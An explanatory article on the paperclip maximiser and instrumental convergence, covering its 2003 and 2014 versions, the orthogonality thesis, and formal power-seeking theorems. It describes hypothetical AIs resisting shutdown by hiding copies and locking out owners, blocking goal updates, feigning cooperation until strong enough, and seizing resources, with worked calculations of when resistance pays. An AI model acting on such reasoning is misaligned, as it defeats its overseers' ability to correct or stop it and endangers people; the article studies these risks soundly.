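# The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence: what an AI with one production goal would do with industry

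## The thought experiment and the ideas it uses

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it is far more capable than any human and nobody built it to do harm, yet it eventually turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Writers on AI risk use the story to explain instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. The example dates from 2003. Both Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, have a claim to it, though their versions are not quite the same.

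### The versions of 2003 and 2014

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximiser is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Writing about hostile AIs, he mentioned in passing "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to humans only because they judge it with all their moral faculties. Yudkowsky believes that he used the example in an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

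Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer, but academics write conference papers months ahead, so the dates do not settle who thought of paperclips first. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) warns against assuming that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, would have human motives. Such an AI might wish only to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. It might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". The paperclips illustrate that an AI need not have human motives, but this version already includes an AI that defends its goal against its makers.

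Bostrom returns to paperclips later in the paper, when he lists ways a superintelligence could fail to be benevolent. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a machine whose top goal is paperclips. It would transform the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Still, Bostrom thought the overall risk would be smallest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then help against other dangers.

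The best-known version comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, an AI designed to manage production in a factory has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The factory makes the story easier to picture, but it also suggests an employer who wanted paperclips and asked for too many. The 2003 paper mentions no such employer.

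The product is deliberately dull. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry from LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, says paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carry little apparent danger or emotional weight. A reader who hears of an AI that kills people to win a war may blame the war, but could not blame paperclips in the same way.

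Bostrom used the paperclip story to illustrate the danger of building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make one safe, not to predict what will happen. He called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and in 2014 he told an interviewer that he did not expect the paperclip scenario, as such, to happen.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky has since objected to the popular version, in which someone orders paperclips and the AI obeys too literally. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people specified the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he had in mind a failure of inner alignment, in which people try to instil one goal and the training process leaves the AI with another. His engineers might be trying to teach a research AI to obey orders safely, but they get a machine whose values seem random from a human point of view. The thing that best satisfies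 those values per gram of matter happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip. He has written that a paperclip maximiser "does not come from a paperclip factory AI", and he called that idea silly and a distortion of the original example.

The molecules are tiny because an agent that wants points, and scores one for each object, will make each object as small as it can while the object still counts. Yudkowsky does not think the size is important, since nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be just as worthless. But he treats small squiggles as a real possibility, which makes his version closer to a forecast than Bostrom's. When asked for odds, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on small squiggles, and said the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

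It is harder to establish whether Yudkowsky meant all this in 2003. The sentence he sent to the Extropians list mentions manufacturing and paperclips, but not molecules or training. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reports that at a New York conference that year he compared an AI run amok to the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, a servant that carries out its order too well. The LessWrong wiki entry first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. It also used to state the "originally intended lesson" as fact, but was changed to report what Yudkowsky has since said the lesson was. His later statements are good evidence of what he now thinks the example should teach, but weaker evidence of what it meant at the start.

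Bostrom's paper doesn't exactly fit either reading. It warns of a "big mistake" in designing a goal system, which need not be an order for paperclips, though he goes on to advise care about "what we wish for from a superintelligence". The disagreement matters a good deal for preventing the outcome, because a more careful instruction would help against the first failure but do little against the second. It matters much less for predicting what the AI does once it has the goal.

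### Goals and utilities in a small factory

Answering that question requires a few terms, mostly from decision theory. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. For the paperclip maximiser, making paperclips is the final goal, and obtaining steel wire and electricity are instrumental goals. "Wants" here means only that the agent chooses its actions to achieve the goal, and doesn't imply any feeling. People also pursue some instrumental goals without feeling a desire for them. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, as Bostrom has pointed out, but most file one to avoid trouble with their other plans.

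People confused the two kinds of goal early on. In an exchange on another mailing list, continued by Yudkowsky (2004) in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, one message described an AI that learns whatever it needs for turning everything into paperclips while "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson replied that such an AI might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which hold paper better, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. That would make sense if the AI's final goal were to keep documents together. But the maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips, so it would have no reason to spend plastic on report covers when it could make more paperclips instead.

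A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how much the agent values it. Suppose that an AI runs a small factory, and that its utility function simply counts the paperclips the factory makes this year. It has two plans. If it runs the old presses as they are, it will certainly make 10 million paperclips. If it installs presses of a new design, there is a 60 per cent chance that they work and the factory makes 20 million, and a 40 per cent chance that they jam and it makes only 4 million. The expected utility of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the new presses that is

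0.6 × 20 million + 0.4 × 4 million = 13.6 million.

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it installs the new presses. A human manager with a payroll to meet might well prefer the safe 10 million.

Now add a third plan, which is to keep the old presses and run them all night on electricity that the local hospital needs, for a certain 15 million. The utility function has no entry for patients. The maximiser takes the electricity, without any ill will towards the hospital, because 15 is more than 13.6. If there is an even chance that inspectors will notice and close the factory after its first 3 million paperclips, the sum changes to

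0.5 × 15 million + 0.5 × 3 million = 9 million,

and the AI goes back to the new presses. An outside observer would now see a factory that leaves the hospital alone, and might take this for consideration. It would last only as long as the inspectors could close the factory.

This toy AI cares about one year's output, whereas the standard definition covers the lifetime of the universe. The short reference entry *Paperclip maximizer*, by Yudkowsky and others, makes utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The trillionth paperclip is therefore worth as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the AI never has enough. The AI doesn't need unlimited computing power to meet this definition. It may overlook many possible plans, but when it has evaluated the consequences of any two, it must always prefer the one it expects to lead to more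 paperclips.

### Two theses

The thought experiment assumes that a highly intelligent AI could have making paperclips as its final goal. This assumption rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out this thesis together with the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals as its two axes, on which possible agents can lie at almost any point. On this view, an AI could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculating the digits of pi.

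Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still believe that a life spent on paperclips is irrational, or that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and does not establish how likely a paperclip goal is or how easily engineers could give an AI the goal they intended. Critics have attacked it on several grounds.

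Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on two papers that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008, has two parts. The first is that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those instrumental goals. Bostrom named five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The first part is a claim about the world, where energy, for example, is useful for counting sand as well as for making wire. The second is a prediction about agents, and it depends on their intelligence because an agent must notice that something is useful before pursuing it for that reason.

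The paperclip story fails if either the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis is false. If orthogonality were false, and any sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about human welfare, a superintelligence could still work out how many paperclips the Earth's iron would make, but making them would no longer be its goal. If a brilliant AI could have the paperclip goal but instrumental convergence were false, there would be no reason to expect it to seek resources beyond its own wire and presses.

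Bostrom drew a separate conclusion from each thesis. The first implies that people cannot assume a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or a lack of greed. The second implies that they cannot assume an AI with a harmless-sounding goal will not interfere with them, since in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Good behaviour that rests only on instrumental reasons, like that of the factory under inspection, could end as soon as the situation changed. Yudkowsky also separated the premises in a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib, where he used the paperclip maximiser to illustrate the second.

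For the AI to expand from a factory into space, the story must assume, in addition to the theses, that its goal has no upper limit and that it is powerful enough to overcome resistance. Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He wrote that when several agents of similar power compete, the strategic considerations are complicated and not yet fully understood.

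They also don't specify whether an AI that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible would run ordinary factories harder or do something else. In an early version of the LessWrong entry, an AI of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them, all of which an ordinary company could do. In 2003, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop more advanced technologies, including space probes that copy themselves and molecular manufacturing, the proposed production of goods by machines that place molecules under precise control. A wire-bending press could hardly make Yudkowsky's tiny molecular shapes.

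## How a paperclip goal leads to other goals

However it makes paperclips, a paperclip maximiser has to keep operating, keep its goal and obtain raw materials. Nobody has to program in these aims, because they follow from the paperclip goal together with certain beliefs about the world. An AI with different beliefs might lack them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such aims drives, meaning tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess robot. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that without very careful design the robot would resist unplugging, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom's five instrumental goals largely overlap with these drives, and he wrote more about the cases in which each of them fails.

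### Self-preservation

The basic argument is simple: a paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make more paperclips once it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the chess version and explain it to his friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face and screaming. Bostrom's conditions are that the AI's goal must extend some way into the future, and the AI must expect to be able to help achieve it if it is still around. The AI need not value its survival for its own sake.

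An AI that manages a paperclip factory and expects a shutdown to reduce output would keep a backup of its software in another building, install a generator and find out who has the authority to cut the power. It would treat a fire in the server room and a board decision to close the plant as the same kind of problem, because either would mean fewer paperclips.

If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down early will achieve less of it, whatever most other goals are like. *The Veto Variable* (2026) separates this point from the broader question of what agents with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow examined that question in *Instrumental Convergence?* and found only biases towards certain choices, with no guarantees. The loss from a shutdown gives the AI a reason to prevent it, but the AI still has to compare that loss with what it would give up by preventing the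 shutdown.

An AI sometimes has no reason to preserve itself, because shutting it down would not set back its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds that a coffee robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. Similarly, the toy AI that counts a single year's paperclips would have no reason to keep running once that year ended. If an identical AI in another plant can do the work equally well, the first has no reason to stop someone from scrapping its computer. If the owners want to replace it with a better AI that has the same goal, it should help them.

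An AI may also be unable to consider the relevant plans. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post on a Utrecht University site, attacks Omohundro's argument as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have". An ordinary chess program searches only through moves on a board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging it. This is a fair objection to the term "chess robot" if the term suggests any program that plays chess. But Omohundro had in mind a system that models how its actions affect the world, including itself, and the paperclip maximiser is such a system by definition.

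*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a different objection, that agents usually have several goals, and survival may help with one and hinder another. An agent that values paperclips among other things therefore won't necessarily try to survive. The story avoids this objection only by giving the maximiser a single goal. A factory AI that cared about paperclips, but also cared strongly enough about following its owners' decisions, might let them switch it off.

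### The off switch

Suppose that the owners of the factory announce a review, after which they may switch the AI off for good. The AI can comply, or it can resist, perhaps by hiding a copy of itself and locking the owners out. Let V be the number of clips it will make if it keeps running, q the chance of shutdown if it complies, p the chance that it survives if it resists, and c the cost of resisting, measured in clips. Complying is worth (1 − q)V clips on average, and resisting is worth pV − c. The AI therefore resists only if

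pV − c > (1 − q)V,

or, after dividing by V and rearranging,

p > 1 − q + c/V.

If q is 0.05, the AI should resist only if p, its chance of winning, is greater than 0.95 plus c/V. With V at 1 billion clips and c at 10 million, that means a chance above 96 per cent. Complying has an expected value of 950 million clips. A weak AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning would expect only 290 million from resisting, so it complies. A strong AI with a 99 per cent chance resists, because it would expect 980 million clips, 30 million more than from complying.

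The size of V has a limited effect on the decision because it appears on both sides of the comparison. An AI with a trillion clips at stake still needs a chance of winning above 95 per cent, since resistance has to be safer than waiting for the review to end. If resisting means giving up more than 50 million of the original billion clips, even an AI certain to win will comply. The chance of shutdown, q, matters a great deal. If the owners have already decided to switch the AI off, q is 1, the threshold falls to c/V, and an AI with a 2 per cent chance of winning has reason to resist.

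This assumes that the AI makes the same number of clips whether it complies or wins. If winning would free it from its owners' limits and let it make 20 billion clips instead of 1 billion, the threshold at q = 0.05 drops from 96 per cent to 4.8 per cent. An agent that values every clip equally will accept a gamble it will probably lose if the expected number of clips is higher. It may still prefer to wait. If the AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning expects to have a 99 per cent chance next year, resisting now yields about 6 billion expected clips. Complying now and resisting next year yields about 18.8 billion, after allowing for the 5 per cent chance that this year's review ends in shutdown.

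The owners cannot tell from the AI's cooperation with the review whether it respects their decisions. An AI that respects them would cooperate, but so would a paperclip maximiser that is too weak to win or has reason to wait. If the owners thought these two equally likely before the review, they should still think so afterwards, and ten more reviews of the same kind would not change that. They can rule out only a maximiser that thought it could win at once. To distinguish the remaining two, a review would have to give the AI what it believes is a good chance of winning, and if the AI is right, the owners may not survive. Bostrom writes that the behaviour of an AI that cooperates only for instrumental reasons "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to gain more by destroying humanity.

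However, an AI that overestimates its chances may resist too early and give itself away. Owners would also learn much more from reading the AI's estimates of p and q, if they could, than from watching what it did.

In a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI leaves the switch alone for a better reason. It shares its owner's interests and knows that the owner may have noticed something it has missed, so the owner's wish to use the switch is useful information. The economist Joshua Gans (2017), who describes the model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, observed that this amounts to removing the conflict of interests between the AI and its owner. A paperclip maximiser would defer to an owner who stopped the line because a press was about to explode, but not to one who thought the world had enough paperclips.

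### Goal preservation

Now suppose that the owners plan to keep the AI running but change its goal to making staples through a software update. For paperclip production, the update would be about as bad as a shutdown, and could be worse because the AI would use up wire making staples. Bostrom's argument for what he called goal-content integrity is that an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. To act on that reason, the AI must believe that its later behaviour depends on its later goal, and be able to foresee what the update would do. It might then block the update or corrupt the file. The off-switch calculation applies here too, with q as the chance that the update goes through, and a weak AI may accept the update because it has no better option.

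The argument covers only final goals. The AI would stop trying to buy steel wire if it learnt that another metal made cheaper clips. But it would keep its final goal even if it had full access to its own code. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard reasoning that an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function will never choose an action it predicts will alter that function. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if someone turns a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

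Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and move between machines. The maximiser should prefer having its computer destroyed while a faithful copy runs elsewhere to surviving for a long time with its goal changed to making staples.

An AI may sometimes have reason to change its own goals, and several of these changes would help it make more paperclips. Suppose a wire supplier can inspect the AI's code and will give it credit only if it values paying its debts as an end in itself. The AI may add that value to its goals, and if the change is real, it will still pay after the wire has arrived. Omohundro mentioned a more aggressive version, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and shows others the change to deter attacks. An AI might also delete part of a very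 long utility function to save storage if that part is unlikely ever to affect a decision, though this hardly applies to a goal as short as counting paperclips. Finally, some agents have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the argument itself. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal is at no point irrational in this sense, because it takes suitable means to the goal for as long as it has it, and means-rationality does not require it to pursue a goal it no longer has.

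A critic in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, replied with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. According to the critic, Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue at that point and keeping the goal is necessary to get it painted.

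Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it has stopped having the goal. The critic answered that neglecting a necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

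Which side is right about an AI depends on how the AI evaluates the future. Suppose that two actions each make 10 paperclips today, but the second also changes the AI's goal to making cakes. If the AI keeps its goal, it will make another 990 paperclips over the following days. An AI that considers only today is indifferent between the two actions. An AI that counts paperclips over its whole future, and judges that future by its current goal, keeps the goal because doing so yields 1,000 paperclips rather than 10. A third kind of AI judges each future day by whatever goal it will have on that day. As one participant in the discussion noted, it would want to change its goal at once to something very easy to achieve, so it would neglect paperclips.

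The paperclip maximiser is of the second kind by definition, since its utility function counts all the paperclips there will ever be. The timing objection makes no practical difference for that AI, and Southan does not claim that it does. He replied in the LessWrong discussion that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, that the paper does not predict what AIs will do, and that people will plausibly build AIs which guard their goals. He denies that instrumental rationality alone requires every agent to preserve its goals. That narrow claim seems right, because goal preservation follows from a particular way of caring about the future. Not every conceivable agent cares about the future in that way, and people do not always do so. Bostrom gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may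 not like children now.

### Cognitive enhancement

Better thinking and more information lead to better decisions, so the AI has reason to improve its own thinking and gather information if it expects this to produce more paperclips than using the same time and computing power in other ways. In the factory, it might study how the cutting tools wear, buy steel price forecasts, and rewrite its own scheduling software.

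The value of information can be exact. The toy AI that gambled on new presses expected 13.6 million paperclips from them, allowing for a 40 per cent chance that they would jam. If a trial could tell it beforehand whether they worked, it would keep the old presses whenever they did not, and its expected output would be

0.6 × 20 million + 0.4 × 10 million = 16 million.

The trial is therefore worth up to 2.4 million paperclips to it. Information that could not change any of its decisions is worth nothing.

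Omohundro expected an AI to remove every irrationality in itself that it could fix without using too many resources. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them and wasting fuel. A factory AI with circular preferences among three wire suppliers would pay a small fee for each switch and never be better off. Bostrom was less sure that an AI would fix such flaws. A bookmaker can exploit an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent.

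Bostrom also allowed that an agent with access to reliable experts might not need much intelligence of its own. An agent's need for intelligence can also shrink, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But he thought an AI with a nearly unlimited goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence, because success could let it shape the whole future.

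But self-improvement puts the goal at risk. Omohundro noted that a change that subtly altered an AI's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He concluded that the AI would study itself closely before changing anything. Gans thought it might refuse some changes altogether.

### Gans's self-regulation argument

Gans based his argument on Piccione and Rubinstein's model of a jungle economy, in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. The model's first results match the usual paperclip argument. If an AI is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them. The same happens if the AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain it, so long as each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up.

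Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI must therefore decide whether to switch on a power-seeking AI, which presents it with the same control problem its own makers faced. In Gans's definition, one agent has a control problem with another when their interests differ and the second is stronger and wants more resources than the first and everyone weaker possess. The power-seeker meets all three conditions. It would take everything, including the paperclip AI's wire, and use it to gain more power. The paperclip AI prefers some paperclips to none, so it leaves the power-seeker switched off.

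The paperclip AI would still switch on research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI would have the same reason as the paperclip AI not to create an AI that seeks power. In this model, the paperclip AI gets better at making paperclips but never becomes able to seize anything, so it must trade for its materials.

Gans argued that telling the power-seeker to hand over whatever it seizes would not save the usual account, because it could never be certain that its work was done. It might think that more power would be needed later, and it might be unable to switch itself back on. It would therefore keep running, using resources that could have become paperclips.

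The argument changes greatly if the AI can copy its goal exactly. It would then not need a servant that gathers power and hands over what it gains. It could build a stronger AI with the same goal, and the first of Gans's three conditions would fail because the two would have the same interests. The new AI might dismantle its maker for the metal, and its maker would not object if that meant more paperclips. Gans conceded that the control problem comes back if an AI can improve while committing itself to its original goal, but he left open whether an AI could do this.

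A reader's comment in *AI and the paperclip problem*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests that an AI could pass on its goal fairly easily, since the goal already exists as code, whereas people have never managed to write theirs down. Another reader replied that a goal can exist in code without being in a module that can be removed and reused. The answer may depend on the version of the thought experiment. Bostrom's factory AI has a goal that its programmers designed, and it might be able to pass that goal on unchanged. Yudkowsky's AI has a goal that training produced by accident, and it might understand that goal no better than its makers do. It could still copy itself whole, and a thousand identical copies would have more power than one while keeping the same goal. Gans's model excludes this route because agents in it cannot form coalitions to increase their power.

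The AI does not need to be sure that the copy is exact. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter account for economists, Gans allowed that the worst outcome might follow if AIs could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". The first LessWrong reader pointed out that the AI would need much less confidence than that. Suppose that the factory AI expects to make 1 billion paperclips itself, and that a stronger AI would make 1 trillion if it kept the goal and none if it did not. The factory AI should then build the stronger one if the chance of it keeping the goal is above one in a thousand. The reader added that people who doubt their own solution can wait for others with similar values to find a better one, but a paperclip maximiser knows that nobody else is working on its problem.

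Gans's result therefore holds only if the chance of a successful copy is close to zero, and his two assumptions in effect make it so. He published the paper in the journal *AI & SOCIETY* in 2026, nine years after he first circulated it. It is probably most useful as a list of what would have to be true for a paperclip AI to restrain itself.

### Better technology

Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as more efficient ways of turning inputs into something the agent values. The AI has reason to pursue an improvement only if it expects to gain more than it loses by inventing it, installing it and learning to use it. Suppose a new cutter gets 2 per cent more paperclips out of the same wire, but fitting it stops the line for ten days. A factory that makes 10 million paperclips a year would lose about 270,000 during the stoppage and then gain 200,000 each year. The toy AI whose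 goal covers only one year's output would keep the old cutter, while an AI whose goal covers all future output would install the new one.

Even a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop a technology, because it had no use for it or because development would take too many resources. Bostrom also suggested that an AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a breakdown worse. For example, if the maximiser consisted of many copies, and one copy's goal might change from making paperclips to making staples, inventing a weapon that a single copy could use against the rest would be unwise.

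Technology also determines what counts as a resource. As Gans pointed out, making paperclips by today's methods requires certain metals and machines, and once the AI has enough of those, more timber or farmland would not help it make more clips. It has no reason to take them until it learns how to use them. An AI that invests in research therefore expands the range of things it has reason to acquire.

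### Resource acquisition

Matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any goal, so the paperclip AI will try to get more of them whenever it expects a net gain in paperclips. In the factory, it will seek wire, electricity and floor space, and then money to buy more of each. Its utility function does not depend on who had these things before. Omohundro said that such an agent would not "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

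Bostrom argued that a superintelligence without rivals would often keep seeking more resources indefinitely, even if its goal covered only a small region. An AI that cared only about paperclips on Earth could still use material from other planets for computers that plan how to use the Earth and for defences to protect it. Once it had spacecraft that could copy themselves, collecting more material would take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it. This would hold even if the AI gave less weight to paperclips the further in the future they were. It would care little about what a probe launched in 100 million years might bring back, but for the same reason it would care little about the resources used to launch it.

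The subgoal of acquiring resources weakens when they are hard to obtain or use. An AI that can't easily collect raw materials or turn them into anything useful may do better to use what it has to make paperclips now. An AI that arrives late may find that others already own everything within reach. A few final goals work directly against acquisition. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The paperclip goal has no such limit, so the AI is restrained by the difficulty of obtaining each further tonne of steel, including the trouble that its present owners could make.

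## What has been proved about instrumental convergence

Each argument so far has been about a single goal, usually making paperclips. Examples cannot establish Bostrom's thesis, because it covers a wide range of final goals, including ones nobody has thought of. Several writers have therefore treated the AI's goal as unknown and tried to prove which choices would best serve most goals. They have proved a good deal, but only for simplified worlds, and the results depend heavily on how one counts goals.

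### A counting argument

Suppose that an AI can let its owners switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and then bring about whichever it likes of n other outcomes. Nobody knows what it wants, so let a random draw give every outcome a utility, without favouring any of them and without ties. The AI's favourite is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 outcomes. Staying on is therefore the best choice with probability

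n/(n + 1).

Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, and every possible outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favourite. The chance that the AI chooses to stay on is 50 per cent if staying on also leads to one outcome, 90 per cent if it leads to 9, and 99 per cent if it leads to 99. The AI is more likely to stay on when doing so leads to more of the outcomes it might want, but an AI whose favourite outcome requires shutdown will choose shutdown.

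The number n counts only outcomes that the AI can choose between. If staying on led to one of the n outcomes at random, with equal odds and no further choice for the AI, it would be comparing one random utility with the average of n others. If high and low utilities are equally likely, it would then prefer shutdown half the time, however large n was. Staying on is attractive because it gives the AI control later, and most of the formal work is about defining that control, which researchers call power.

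### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known theorems about instrumental convergence. They apply to Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system learns from rewards. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action that determines the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

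The agent gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 10. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total, and V*(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

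Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state has high power if an agent starting there would do well on average, whatever its reward function R turned out to be:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

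Their main illustration has a shutdown state and two rooms. In one move the agent can shut down for ever, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never go back. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay at only one of them and must leave the other after a single step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets only that state's reward, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. An agent at a spot in the right room can pick the better of two random rewards, so its power is 2/3. At the left-hand spot where the agent can stay, its power is about 0.58 if it is very patient, because when the other spot has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

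If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, going right is best in about 47 per cent of such draws, going left in 29 per cent and shutting down in 24 per cent.

### What "most" goals means

Those percentages hold only for one way of drawing the rewards. To avoid relying on any particular way, Turner and colleagues defined "most" by permutation. They start with a reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible order. Going right is better than going left for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the reorderings strictly favour right as strictly favour left. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else favours shutdown, but moving the 1 to a spot in the room on the right makes it favour going right.

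The proof pairs each reward function with the one made by swapping the rewards of the left and right rooms, spot for spot. If the agent did better by going left before the swap, it does better by going right afterwards, because it can do everything in the right room that it could have done in the left. The reverse doesn't always hold, because in the right room it can also stay at the second spot. So the reward functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

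Two theorems generalise this, and both hold for every discount rate. The first is that an agent has at least as much power in one state as in another, for most reward functions, if the futures open to it in the first state include a copy of those open to it in the second. The second is that an action that opens the larger set of futures is optimal for at least as many reward functions as an action that opens the smaller set, provided that the agent cannot reach either set by another route.

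Exact copies of this kind are rare, so Turner and his co-authors added a result for agents that care only about average reward. For these agents, only end points matter, which are the states or cycles where an agent can remain for ever. The agents tend to end up in the larger collection of end points. A shutdown state is a single end point with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. When a ghost catches the player in Pac-Man, the game stops on one final screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of end points. Avoiding immediate death is therefore usually optimal, even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

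"At least as many" guarantees only half of the reorderings. The counting argument gives the higher figure of n/(n + 1) because all n outcomes the AI can reach by staying on are interchangeable with the one outcome of shutdown, so only one reordering in n + 1 makes shutdown lead to the AI's favourite. Turner and his co-authors left open whether more of these symmetries always mean a stronger incentive.

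It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for those functions.

The definition also assumes that the agent can always find its best policy. A person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to call that a power to win the lottery. The paper therefore gives a second definition, based on the best policy the agent knows. Suppose an agent has five possible end points, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its power is 1/2 if it moves blindly, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of them, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. On this definition, an agent can gain power by learning about the world,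 which fits Bostrom's list of five instrumental goals, where better thinking is one of the five.

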